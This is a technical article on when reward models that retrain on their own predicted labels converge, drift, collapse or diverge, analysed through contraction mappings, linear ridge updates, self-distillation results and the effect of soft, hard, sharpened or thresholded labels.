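# Stability conditions for reward models trained on their own predictions

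## How a reward model comes to learn from its own scores

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's output or gives the probability that one output is better than another. Developers of language models use these scores to train the policy, the model that writes the responses, to write responses that score higher. The reward model normally learns from people who compare pairs of responses and mark the better one. Because these comparisons take time and money, developers have begun to let the reward model supply some of its own training labels. They label new data with the current model, retrain on the result, and repeat.

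A reward model trained on its own scores can settle, drift or diverge. Mathematicians have studied repeated updates for more than a century, and reinforcement learning researchers have worked since the 1980s with a method that has the same structure. Their work provides stability conditions that anyone training such a model can try to check.

### From comparisons to scores

The usual reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes. Two responses A and B to the same prompt receive scores a and b. The Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons, converts the scores into the probability that a judge would pick A:

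P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the formula gives a probability of 0.82 that the judge picks A. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's choice. If the judge picked A, the penalty is 0.20 and training widens the gap slightly. If the judge picked B, the penalty is 1.70 and training pushes to narrow the gap about four and a half times as hard. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, which is a standard way of fitting yes-or-no data.

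The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores, and it is one half when the scores are equal. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores.

The penalty does not depend on where the label came from. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists human annotators, expert raters, AI feedback and automatic verifiers as possible sources, and the reward model's own earlier prediction can also serve as one. Most papers call such a label a pseudo-label, though self-label is plainer. It can be hard, recording only which response scored higher, or soft, keeping the probability (0.82 in the example above).

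### Why human labels run short

Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human comparison costs at least a dollar, and sometimes more than ten, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent. Meta collected over a million human comparisons for the reward models behind *Llama 2* (2023), which would cost over a million dollars today even at Lambert's lowest price. Collecting human comparisons is also slow. Lambert says a small contract with a data vendor, worth about half a million dollars, typically runs for six weeks, and the buyer should expect to throw away a good part of the early batches.

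The labels also become a little less useful with each new version of the policy, because comparisons help most when the responses in them come from the current policy or a similar one. Lambert notes that little of this is well documented, though the developers of several well-known models repeatedly collected new comparisons. A third difficulty is that no one can collect comparisons for every subject that users might raise.

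Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. Noise tends to average out as the data grow, but bias does not. When a reward model labels its own training data, the bias from one round enters the training data for the next.

### Three ways for an output to become a label

In the most direct loop, a reward model labels unlabelled pairs and then trains on those labels. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-billion-parameter model on a quarter of a labelled dataset and then used it to label the rest. They kept only labels the model gave a probability of at least 0.8, retrained it, and repeated the process. *GRAM-R²* (2025) similarly labels data batch by batch, with a reward model that also writes out reasons for its verdicts. *ConsistRM* (2026)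 combines the model's current prediction with an average of stored labels from earlier rounds.

The most recent example, *PerSPL* (2026), learns the preferences of individual users, and its training loss shows the structure plainly. Leaving aside a regularisation term, the loss in every round after the first is

α × (loss on human labels) + (1 − α) × (loss on self-labels)

The human-label weight, α, is between 0 and 1. The first round uses human labels alone. Each later round starts from a randomly reinitialised network, so only the self-labels pass from one round to the next.

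Developers have also used self-labelling on a large scale. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier for mathematical proofs that improved without further human annotation. Its developers used extra computation to check proofs that were hard to verify, then trained the verifier on the resulting labels. These labels are more reliable than a single guess by the same model because more computation goes into each one.

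A different loop arises within a single worked solution. A process reward model scores every step of a solution, but often only the final answer has a known outcome. *TDRM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) ties the last step to that outcome. It computes the label for each earlier step from the rewards along the way and the model's own current score for a step one to three places later. The earlier step's label therefore changes whenever the later step's score does. Training computes these labels as it goes, without a separate relabelling pass.

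In the remaining kind of loop, the model scores responses that it wrote itself. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a version of Llama 2 write four responses to each prompt and grade them out of five against written criteria. They then trained the model to favour the best of the four over the worst. They ran two such rounds after initial training on human-written examples. The model improved at both following instructions and grading, though they expected the effect to level off eventually. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version without written grading, where the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. Training on that reward makes responses that were already likely even more likely. Unlike the other loops, this one changes the data as well as the labels, because each round changes the responses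 that the next round will score.

### Temporal-difference learning

Reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent learns to act from rewards, has long used the score of a later step to label an earlier one. This method is called temporal-difference learning, and *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) traces it to work by Sutton in 1988.

The learner wants to know the value of a situation, meaning the total reward to expect from there on. Later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps further off counts for about a third as much. One way to estimate a value is to play to the end, add up the discounted rewards and average over many attempts. That is sound but slow, and the totals can vary wildly. Temporal-difference learning takes one step and then moves the old estimate part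 of the way toward

reward + γ × (current estimate for the next situation)

Suppose the current estimate is 0.50. The agent takes a step, receives no reward, and reaches a situation estimated at 0.80. With γ = 0.9, the target is 0.72. This is 0.22 above the current estimate, so a learning rate of 0.1 raises the estimate to 0.522.

The 0.80 in that calculation was itself an estimate. Building a training target from the model's own current estimate is called bootstrapping. It lets the model learn after every step, but Bista warns that a poor estimate in one place becomes a poor target in another. For a table of values with known dynamics and γ below 1, the full update provably converges. That guarantee no longer holds when a neural network learns from data gathered under a different policy, and the estimates can then grow without bound.

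A self-labelling reward model closely resembles temporal-difference learning. Both train on a target that mixes outside evidence (a human label or a reward) with the learner's own current output. The self-label weight 1 − α determines the learner's share of the target in the reward model, as the discount factor γ does in temporal-difference learning.

### Update maps, fixed points and contraction

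In each round of the loop, a function called the update map, written T, turns one reward model into another. A fixed point is a model that T leaves unchanged, meaning that labeling the data with it and retraining on those labels produces the same model.

To ask whether a loop approaches a fixed point, one needs a distance between models. Raw scores make a poor measure, because two models whose scores differ by a constant agree on every comparison. The gap between their preference probabilities on a given set of pairs serves better. With a distance in hand, T is a contraction if there is a single number q below 1, the contraction rate, such that for any two models x and y

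distance(T(x), T(y)) ≤ q × distance(x, y)

Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that if T is a contraction that maps a complete space into itself, then T has exactly one fixed point, and applying T repeatedly converges to that point from any starting point. A space is complete if it has no missing limit points, as is the case for the space of all lists of real numbers of a given length.

Starting from 10, the rule "halve a number and add 1" gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5. Starting from −6, it gives −2, 0, 1, 1.5. The distance between the two runs halves each round, from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and 1, so q is one half. Both runs approach 2, the only number the rule leaves unchanged. q also bounds the error remaining after any number of rounds.

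The requirement that a single q work everywhere is easy to overlook. Consider the rule "add to a number its own reciprocal", applied to numbers from 1 upward. Each step brings any two of these numbers closer together. But starting from 1, the rule gives 2, 2.5, 2.9 and so on without limit, because the gap between two numbers shrinks by a smaller proportion as the numbers grow. So when two training runs seem to be approaching each other, that is weak evidence that either is converging.

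Uniqueness also gives a practical way to detect that a loop is not a contraction. If a loop is a contraction, two runs on the same data from different starting models must reach the same result, apart from the randomness of training. If they settle far apart, the loop is not a contraction over the region that contains both results.

### Five ways a loop can go

Ideally, training converges to a good model, meaning that its predictions stop changing and agree with human judgments that were not used in training.

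A loop can also converge to a bad model. This can happen through confirmation bias, where wrong self-labels teach the model to repeat its own mistakes with more confidence. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) treats this as a risk from the start of training, when the scores of good and bad responses still overlap heavily. Its method therefore gives the labelled data the most weight until the two groups separate.

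Drift is movement that the data doesn't correct. A change of 0.01 per round is hard to notice in one round but adds up to 1 after a hundred. The overall level of Bradley–Terry scores is an obvious candidate for drift, since comparisons depend only on the differences between scores and can't correct a shift in all of them.

In a collapse, the loop converges to a model that no longer tells inputs apart or that is totally confident in one answer. If every response gets the same score, every preference probability is one half, and so is every soft self-label. Retraining on those labels alone can return the same model, so it is a stable fixed point even though it is useless. Lambert discusses a related problem, the "model collapse" of language models that train repeatedly on their own text and lose rare facts and styles. Lambert reads the evidence as showing that mixing in human data, using several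 different teacher models and filtering strictly largely avoid it. That evidence comes from models that write text, so it applies to reward models only by analogy.

Divergence, finally, is growth without bound in the scores or the weights, of the kind that repeated doubling produces from any number except zero.

Three of these five look the same from inside the loop. A good model, a bad one and a collapsed one can all be stable, and Banach's theorem cannot distinguish them because a stable model need not be correct. If the rule above is changed to "halve a number and add 3", the contraction rate is still one half, but every starting number now leads to 6. If the right answer was 2, the loop reaches the wrong answer as quickly and reliably as it would have reached the right one.

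In a 2024 experiment, He and colleagues retrained a two-billion-parameter reward model on its own labels for three rounds. They tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two responses first. Average accuracy rose from 52.4% before self-labelling to 55.3%, 62.2% and then 62.5%, with almost no gain in the last round. On the benchmark's harder chat comparisons, accuracy barely changed over the three rounds and ended at 35.7%, well below the 50% expected by chance. He and colleagues attribute the low score to a conflict between two parts of the test, one favouring long answers and the other short ones, which a small model struggles to satisfy together. Self-labelling did not cause it, since the same model scored 37.5% on these comparisons when trained on the original labels for the whole dataset.

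## Writing the loop as an update and finding its rate

A neural network's update map has no simple formula, so its contraction rate is hard to calculate. Elementary algebra gives both the fixed point and the rate for a simpler loop, in which the reward model is linear in its weights, the training loss is squared error, and the self-labels are soft. Linearity is a realistic assumption because it holds when a developer freezes the language model and trains only the layer that produces the score.

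### One round of the loop

Each response has a list of numerical features, and x is response A's features minus response B's. The model predicts that A's score exceeds B's by w · x, the sum of the feature differences, each multiplied by its weight. A human label y gives what this gap should be.

Retraining looks for the weights that make the sum of three quantities as small as possible:

- the squared difference between w · x and y, added up over the human-labelled comparisons
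- the squared difference between w · x and the current model's own prediction, added up over the unlabelled comparisons
- the ridge penalty, which is λ times the sum of the squared weights and keeps them small

At the minimum the slope of this sum is zero. Solving for the weights gives

next weights = (L + U + λI)⁻¹ (b + U × current weights)

Here L is the labelled covariance, a matrix whose entry for each pair of features is the sum of their products over the human-labelled comparisons. U is the corresponding matrix for the unlabelled comparisons. The vector b contains, for each feature, the sum of its products with the human labels. I is the identity matrix, so λI has λ in each diagonal entry.

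With a single feature, all of these are ordinary numbers. If L = 1, U = 9, b = 2 and there is no penalty, the next weight is (2 + 9 × current weight) / 10. Starting from 0, the weight goes to 0.2, 0.38 and 0.54, and then approaches 2.

To find the fixed point, set the next weights equal to the current ones. The term U × weights then appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

fixed point = (L + λI)⁻¹ b

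This is ordinary ridge regression on the human labels alone. The unlabelled data don't affect it, so in the example the answer is 2 for any U. Soft self-labels of this kind add no information, however many there are. If the first round trains on human labels alone with the same penalty, the loop starts at its fixed point, and every later round returns the same model.

The result is old. Krijthe and Loog (2016), in *Optimistic Semi-supervised Least Squares Classification*, trace the procedure to Yates in 1933 and to Healy and Westmacott in the 1950s, who filled in missing outcomes in a regression with the regression's own predictions. They did this to make the calculation convenient, not necessarily to improve the estimate. Krijthe and Loog restricted the soft labels to the range from 0 to 1 and got a different, generally better classifier. Under this restriction, a prediction of 1.3 becomes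 a label of 1, which differs from the model's own prediction, so retraining on it changes the model.

Reward models usually train with the Bradley–Terry penalty instead of squared error, but the cancellation still holds. When the model's probability equals its soft label, that comparison has no effect on the weights, so the human labels and the ridge penalty alone determine the fixed point. The same argument covers a neural network that has converged on its human labels and continues training from there, but a network that restarts from random weights may converge to a different solution. The gains that He and colleagues measured over three rounds must therefore have come from something the linear loop leaves out, such as their confidence threshold, their hard labels or changes in the network's own features.

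### The rate in each direction

Call the difference between the current weights and the fixed point the error. Subtracting the fixed point from both sides of the update gives

next error = (L + U + λI)⁻¹ U × current error

The matrix shrinks the error by different amounts in different directions, where a direction is a particular combination of features. Its eigenvalues are the shrinkage factors, and the largest of them is the contraction rate q. Each factor has the form

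unlabelled variation / (labelled variation + unlabelled variation + λ)

with both variations measured along the direction in question. None of these quantities can be negative, so the factor lies between 0 and 1. The error cannot grow, and it cannot swing back and forth across the fixed point either.

The guarantee applies to a distance based mainly on predictions. This distance is the squared difference between two models' predicted gaps, summed over all comparisons, plus λ times the squared difference between their weights. The weights can move further apart for a round while this distance shrinks, so anyone who tracks a run by comparing weights may wrongly conclude that it is unstable.

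In the single-feature example the rate is 9/10, so halving the error takes about 7 rounds. With ten times as much unlabelled data, the rate rises to 90/91, or about 0.989, and halving the error takes about 63 rounds. The fixed point stays the same, so the extra self-labelled data slows the correction of mistakes without improving the final answer.

Suppose next that the loss averages within each group of labels, giving human labels the weight α and self-labels the weight 1 − α, and that both groups contain the same mix of inputs. The rate is then at most 1 − α. With α at 0.25, the error falls by at least a quarter every round. The matching mix is essential, because even a large α does not reduce the error on a kind of response that people never labelled.

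The Bradley–Terry penalty changes the rate because it weights comparisons unequally. Near the fixed point, a comparison to which the model gives probability p has weight p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99. With no ridge penalty and equal numbers of human-labelled and unlabelled comparisons that vary equally along some direction, squared error gives a rate of 0.5. If the human-labelled comparisons are all easy (p = 0.99) and the unlabelled ones are all close calls (p = 0.5), the Bradley–Terry rate is 0.25/0.2599, or about 0.96, so the human labels do little to stabilize the loop.

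### Drift where people have labelled nothing

The factor equals 1 in any direction where the unlabelled comparisons vary, the human-labelled ones do not, and there is no penalty. Suppose people have compared essays and arithmetic solutions but no computer programs. The human data then don't constrain the weight on a feature that appears only in programs. Each self-label matches the prediction of the model that produced it, so retraining returns the weight the model already had, and every value of that weight is a fixed point.

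This would be harmless if each round reproduced the weights exactly, but training visits examples in a random order, stops short of the exact minimum and often uses a new sample of unlabelled pairs. If these effects add an independent random error of typical size 0.1 in each round, the errors add up like the steps of a random walk, because nothing removes them at rate 1. The spread of the total error after n rounds is 0.1 × √n, which reaches 1.0 after 100 rounds.

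At a rate below 1, every old error shrinks by the factor q in each round, and the spread levels off at

noise per round / √(1 − q²)

For a rate of q = 0.9, the spread levels off at about 0.23. For q = 0.99, it reaches 0.66 after 100 rounds and eventually approaches 0.71. Over a short run, a loop with a rate this close to 1 is hard to tell from one that drifts.

A ridge penalty removes drift in the strict sense but does not supply the missing human judgments. Suppose the unlabelled variation in the programming direction is 1,000 and λ is 1. The factor is then 0.999, and the spread takes more than a thousand rounds to level off at about 2.2. The weight fluctuates around zero because only the penalty and the self-labels act on it, so the penalty has replaced drift with a slow collapse in that direction. Human comparisons of programs with a labelled variation of only 100 would lower the factor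 to 0.91, and the weight would settle near the value those comparisons support.

Comparisons cannot correct the overall level of the scores. In a linear model without a penalty, that level stays constant. In a neural network, the same weights influence many outputs, so updates made for other reasons can shift it. This shift matters to developers who compare scores across prompts or against a fixed threshold.

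### Two bounds on the error

The figure of 0.23 assumes that the errors of different rounds are independent. A flaw in the training procedure may instead push the same way every time. For the worst case, suppose that each round lands within a distance ε of where the exact update would have put it. This round's error counts in full, last round's has shrunk to at most q × ε, the one before to at most q² × ε, and so on. After many rounds the total distance from the fixed point is at most

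ε / (1 − q)

With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.9, the bound ε/(1 − q) is 1.0, more than four times the spread from independent noise. The argument uses only the definition of a contraction, so it holds for any loop with a known rate, linear or not.

The fixed point may itself be wrong, and a similar argument limits how wrong. Imagine giving the loop the true reward, meaning the scores it is supposed to learn, and running one exact round. Let δ be the distance by which that round moves the model away from the truth. The next round moves it by at most q × δ, the one after by at most q² × δ, and the steps add up to at most

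δ / (1 − q)

If one round moves a correct model by 0.05 and q = 0.9, the final error can therefore be as large as 0.5, ten times the one-round error. For the single-feature loop, the final error is exactly 0.5.

In the linear loop, the one-round error at the true reward comes from errors in the human labels and from the ridge penalty. The self-labels add no error there, because a correct model labels correctly. But they raise q, which amplifies the errors from those two sources. The multiplier is 1 / (1 − q), which is 10 when q is 0.9 and 100 when q is 0.99. When both kinds of error are present, their bounds add, so the final distance from the truth is at most (ε + δ) / (1 − q).

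The true reward behind human preferences is unknown, so developers can't measure δ for it directly. But they can measure δ in a simulation by choosing a scoring rule to serve as the true reward, generating the "human" labels from it, and running one round of the loop starting from that rule.

Repeated relabelling can remove an error that remains after labelling once. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) analyses training on a mixture of real labels and labels from another, fixed model. If the share of synthetic labels stays constant, an error remains however much data the learner gets, and its size depends on that share and on the gap between the two models. For example, if the share is 0.75 and the labelling model is off by 0.4, the new model is off by 0.3, assuming unlimited data, the same inputs in both groups and no penalty. If the new model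 then relabels the data and training repeats, the error falls to 0.225, then to 0.17, and approaches zero over further rounds.

### Retraining on the same inputs without human labels

Theorists have studied one version of the loop, self-distillation, in particular detail. A developer trains a model, records its predictions on the training inputs, and then trains a new model of the same design to reproduce those predictions. Because the labelled and self-labelled inputs are identical, theorists can follow each direction separately.

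Suppose for now that only the first fit uses the human labels, so α is 0 from then on. Let d be the eigenvalue of the input covariance in some direction, which measures how much the training inputs vary along it. A ridge fit keeps the fraction d / (d + λ) of the signal in that direction. The next fit uses these shrunken predictions as its labels and keeps the same fraction of the remaining signal.

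With λ = 1, a single fit keeps 0.9 of the signal in a direction with eigenvalue 9 and 0.5 in a direction with eigenvalue 1. After ten fits, the model keeps 0.35 and 0.001. The ratio between the two grows from 1.8 after one fit to more than 350 after ten. The contraction rate is 0.9, which is below 1, so the loop is stable by the definition in Banach's theorem and converges to a model that predicts zero for every input.

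Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, proved that this collapse also happens under a different training rule. Their rule picks the smoothest function, by a chosen measure, whose mean squared error on the targets is at most a tolerance ε. The predictions shrink each round while ε stays fixed, so ε grows relative to the targets and the effective penalty increases. Once the mean squared target is at most ε, the rule picks the zero function, because it meets the tolerance and no function is smoother. The model therefore reaches zero in a finite number of rounds, whereas with a fixed ridge penalty it only approaches zero.

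Mobahi and colleagues also derived a number of rounds that the loop is sure to survive:

(typical label size / √ε − 1) / κ

The typical label size is the root mean square of the original labels, and κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. With labels of typical size 1, a tolerance of 0.0001 and κ = 9, the formula guarantees 11 rounds before collapse. If κ is above 99, it guarantees less than one, although the actual collapse may come much later. The formula is therefore less useful for scheduling a run than for showing that a tighter tolerance postpones the collapse and that very uneven data weaken the guarantee.

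The early rounds can nevertheless help. A flexible model most easily fits noise in the weak directions, and self-distillation shrinks those directions fastest. In a small demonstration, Mobahi and colleagues fitted a curve to 11 noisy points from a sine wave. Repeated fits first improved the curve and then flattened it too much, and after four fits the solution collapsed. They also ran many rounds of self-distillation on image classifiers, using the standard photo collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the original training labels fell over the rounds, while accuracy on test images rose and then fell. A developer who saw only two or three good rounds would have wrongly expected test accuracy to keep rising.

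### Keeping the human labels in every round

Borup and Andersen (2021), in *Even Your Teacher Needs Guidance*, put the human labels back. In each round after the first, their model trains on a mixture with weight α on the original labels and 1 − α on its latest predictions. In a direction with eigenvalue d, the share of the signal that the model keeps then changes according to

next share = d / (d + λ) × (α + (1 − α) × current share)

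The contraction rate in that direction is (1 − α) × d / (d + λ). Setting the next share equal to the current one gives the limit,

d / (d + λ/α)

which is the share that ordinary ridge regression keeps when its penalty is λ/α instead of λ. Borup and Andersen proved this for kernel ridge regression, a form of ridge regression that can use a very large or even infinite set of features.

For the two directions above, the shares develop as follows:

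| Number of fits | α = 0, eigenvalue 9 | α = 0, eigenvalue 1 | α = 0.25, eigenvalue 9 | α = 0.25, eigenvalue 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.20 |

After two fits, the strong direction looks almost the same with and without human labels. The difference becomes clear only in later fits, as the loop approaches a useful limit with human labels and an empty one without them.

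The limit does not depend on using the same inputs twice. If the general linear update gives the human-labelled comparisons weight α and the unlabelled ones weight 1 − α, the unlabelled covariance cancels as before, and the fixed point is (L + (λ/α)I)⁻¹ b. The choice of unlabelled inputs affects only the path and speed of convergence.

Soft self-labels carry no information, but α still changes the solution because lowering it reduces the weight on the human labels while the ridge penalty stays at full strength. The penalty therefore shrinks the solution more. Multiplying λ by α in the self-labelling rounds removes this extra shrinkage and returns the fixed point to the original supervised solution. A developer who wants the shrinkage can reach the same limit as the loop with a single fit using penalty λ/α.

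Any α above zero prevents total collapse under a fixed ridge penalty, but a very small α may not be enough under the tolerance rule of Mobahi and colleagues. Borup and Andersen showed that the model never reaches zero if α times the mean squared human label is greater than the tolerance ε, because the zero function's error on the human labels alone then exceeds ε. With labels of mean square 1 and a tolerance of 0.04, any α above 0.04 prevents total collapse. A model that doesn't collapse may still be far too flat to be useful.

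Borup and Andersen tested the effect of α on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. They ran five rounds of self-distillation for each α from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, restarted the network from random weights each time, and repeated the experiment with four random seeds. Accuracy generally fell from round to round when α was 0.4 or less. It generally rose when α was higher, though the gains shrank close to 1, and the best range was 0.5 to 0.7. A formula adapted from the linear theory gave an estimate of about 0.6 for the best α and required one extra training run per round.

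The agreement between formula and experiment is encouraging, but it comes from one network on one dataset from 2021, and the formula was tested on the same held-out images it used. The range of 0.5 to 0.7 is also specific to that setting, because a model that overfits needs more shrinkage, and hence a lower α, than one that already has a strong penalty.

### What theory since 2025 has added

Borup and Andersen's human labels are the same in every round. Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization*, let new human labels arrive each round and add random noise to the self-labels as well. They studied linear models with more features than training examples that fit their data exactly. After infinitely many rounds, the part of the error that comes from noise is proportional to

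(α² + (1 − α)²) / (α(2 − α))

The numerator is the noise that enters in one round. The denominator is 1 − q² with q = 1 − α, the same quantity that set the spread of 0.23 earlier. The factor is 1 with human labels alone (α = 1) and reaches its minimum of 0.62 when α is also about 0.62, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. At α = 0.1 the factor is 4.3 and at 0.01 it is 49, so the loop comes close to drifting. Garg and colleagues found that the best weight on human labels in ridge regression is at least one half in several common settings.

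These recommendations depend on the noise in the self-labels. The labels are noisy if the reward model samples a written verdict, but not if it reports its probability directly. Without new noise from the self-labels, the same calculation gives a factor of α / (2 − α), which falls toward zero as α does. The model then acts as a running average of the human labels, and a smaller α averages over more batches. The averaging helps only if every round uses new human labels. If the loop reuses one fixed set, the noise in those labels stays in the fixed point.

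Whether self-distillation can improve a particular model depends on its current penalty. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, proved that one round with the best α strictly lowers a ridge model's test error, unless a small change in λ would leave that error unchanged or the extra fit would not alter the model's predictions. This is because training on the model's own predictions, with the same inputs and penalty, changes the fit by exactly λ times the rate at which the fit changes as λ increases. One round therefore moves the model in the direction of a larger penalty. In the weak direction above, the second fit lowers the share from 0.50 to 0.25, which matches this formula exactly.

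If the model has too little penalty, that movement helps, and the best α is below 1. If it has too much, the best α is above 1, which gives the model's own predictions a negative weight and pushes the new model away from them. When the loop restricts α to between 0 and 1, the best choice for an over-penalised model is α = 1, which uses no self-labels.

Dang and colleagues also compared self-distillation with choosing a better λ. On two of four real datasets, the best self-distilled model had a lower test error than ridge regression at any penalty, but on the other two it did no better than ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty. So part of the benefit reported for self-distillation may come only from correcting a badly chosen λ, and a fair test requires tuning the ordinary model first.

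Over several rounds, the result depends on how the labels are stored. The developer can mix the original human labels with the latest predictions, as Borup and Andersen did, or overwrite the labels each round with a mixture of the previous labels and the latest predictions. Dang and colleagues showed that overwriting never raises the test error if the developer chooses the best weight each round. Mixing with the original labels doesn't guarantee this, because there may be no weight α that reproduces the previous round's model.

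That result does not justify overwriting the labels with a fixed-weight mixture. Suppose every round replaces the labels with one quarter of the old labels and three quarters of the latest predictions. For the directions with eigenvalues 9 and 1, the labels keep 0.925 and 0.625 of their signal per round. After ten rounds they keep 0.46 and 0.009, and they continue toward zero. The human signal fades even though the old labels get a quarter of the weight every round, because after the first round those labels already contain predictions. Keeping the original human labels in a separate file, and mixing from that file, prevents this.

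Lecoiu, Mukherjee and Sur (2026), in *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators*, allowed both the weight and the penalty to change in each round. They considered all methods that rescale the directions of the data, including ridge regression and gradient descent. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, a single ridge fit with the right penalty is the best of these methods. If s directions stand out from an otherwise even background, each with a different strength, self-distillation can achieve the optimum in s rounds but generally not in fewer. Using the same penalty in every round is strictly worse.

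This is compatible with the finding that soft self-labels add no information, because every model that Lecoiu and colleagues analyze is a function of the same inputs and human labels. Self-distillation adds settings that control how much to trust each direction, and their method estimates good values for those settings from the training data. The gain comes from a finite number of tuned rounds. A loop that repeats one fixed update until it converges ends at the λ/α solution and loses that flexibility. The optimal schedule is also far from common practice, since all but one of its penalties are negative.

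### Why labels from the same input cannot make this loop diverge

A loop with soft labels can drift, collapse or settle on a wrong answer, but in the linear model the self-labels cannot make its weights grow without bound. The unlabelled variation in the numerator of the shrinkage factor carries the old weights into the next round. The same variation appears in the denominator because the new model is fitted to the self-labels on the same inputs, so the factor cannot exceed 1 for any amount of unlabelled data.

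The loop can diverge when the labels exaggerate the model's predictions. Suppose the labelled variation is 1, the unlabelled variation is 9, there is no penalty, and every self-label is 1.2 times the model's predicted gap. The factor then rises from 0.9 to 1.08, so an error grows by 8% per round and is 47 times its original size after 50 rounds. The loop is stable only while the exaggeration is below 10/9, or about 1.11, and more self-labelled data lowers this limit. Hard labels also exaggerate, since they turn a probability of 0.6 into 1, but they can never exceed 1.

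The guarantee also fails when the label for one input comes from the model's score on another, as when a later step in a solution supplies the label for an earlier one. The numerator then involves two inputs and the denominator only one of them, so the ratio need not be below 1.

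## Choosing the labels: probabilities, hard choices, thresholds and votes

In the linear loop, soft self-labels change how fast the model reaches the answer the human labels support, but not the answer itself. Most published loops use other labels. Some turn each prediction into a definite verdict, and many also discard doubtful predictions or vote among several verdicts. These choices change the update map, as an example with a single pair of responses shows.

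### One pair of responses

Suppose that people who compare responses A and B pick A with probability p, and that the model gives A the probability x. Each round trains the model on human labels for this pair, with weight α, and on its own label for the same pair, with weight 1 − α. The Bradley–Terry penalty is smallest when the model's probability equals the average label, so

next x = α × p + (1 − α) × self-label

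A soft self-label is x itself, so the only fixed point is p. Each round multiplies the distance from p by 1 − α.

A hard self-label is 1 if x is above one half and 0 if x is below it. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.2, the next x is 0.12 + 0.8 = 0.92 if the label is 1 and 0.12 if the label is 0. Both values are fixed points because each produces the same label again. People split 60 to 40 in favor of A on this pair, but the model ends up far too confident, giving A a probability of 92% or, if x started slightly below one half, giving B a probability of 88%.

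The wrong guess survives as long as α × p is below one half, so the human labels overturn it only if

α > 1 / (2p)

For p = 0.9 this requires an α above 0.56, and for p = 0.6 an α above 0.83. Even if everyone prefers A, α must exceed one half. Pairs on which people are almost evenly split need the most human weight, and a first guess is also most likely to be wrong on them.

This loop is not a contraction, because two models that start with predictions of 0.49 and 0.51 are 0.8 apart after one round. A single run still looks very stable, because its prediction stops changing after the first round.

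### Between soft and hard

A developer can also sharpen a soft label without making it fully hard, by multiplying its log-odds by a factor s. The log-odds of a probability x are the logarithm of x / (1 − x). With s = 2, a prediction of 0.6 becomes a label of 0.69, and 0.8 becomes 0.94. An s of 1 leaves the soft label unchanged, and a very large s makes it almost hard.

For s above 1, the sharpened label changes fastest at x = 0.5, where a small change in x changes the label s times as much. The self-label has weight 1 − α, so no change in x can grow by more than the factor (1 − α) × s in a round. The loop is therefore a contraction whenever

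α > 1 − 1/s

Doubling the log-odds requires an α above 0.5, while multiplying them by 1.25 requires only 0.2. The table tracks a model that starts at 0.40, with p = 0.6 and α = 0.2.

| Round | Soft label | Sharpened label, s = 2 | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Limit | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

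The sharpened loop has a second stable fixed point at 0.91, which it reaches from any start above about 0.47.

The condition on α is sufficient but not always necessary. If people split evenly on the pair, any α below 1 − 1/s creates two extra fixed points, one on each side. But if p = 0.6 and s = 2, a numerical check shows that the wrong fixed point disappears once α exceeds about 0.33, although the guarantee begins only at 0.5.

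Training can meet the stability condition and still converge to the wrong probability. With α = 0.6, s = 2 and p = 0.6, every starting point leads to 0.70. The human labels keep the prediction on the correct side of 0.5, but the sharpening makes it overconfident.

Majority votes also sharpen labels. Some reward models write out a verdict, and a developer can sample several verdicts on the same pair and use the majority as the label. If each verdict independently favours A with probability x, a majority of three favours A with probability 3x² − 2x³. The slope of that curve at one half is 1.5, so the guarantee requires an α above 0.33. The slope rises to about 1.9 with five votes and 2.5 with nine, which raises the required α to 0.47 and 0.59. Using the share of votes for A as a soft label adds some noise but no sharpening, because that share is x on average.

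### What a confidence threshold removes

Suppose the developer keeps a hard self-label only when the model gives the chosen response a probability of at least τ, and otherwise trains on the human labels alone. With τ = 0.8, p = 0.6 and α = 0.2, a model that starts anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 moves to 0.6 in one round and stays there, because 0.6 is below the threshold. A model that starts at 0.9 still goes to 0.92, and one that starts at 0.1 still goes to 0.12.

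A confident wrong guess now survives only if α × p is below 1 − τ. For this pair, that lowers the human weight needed to overturn the guess from 0.83 to 0.33. The threshold therefore helps considerably with hesitant errors, but it does nothing about confident ones when α is small, because a confidently wrong label passes the filter as easily as a confidently right one.

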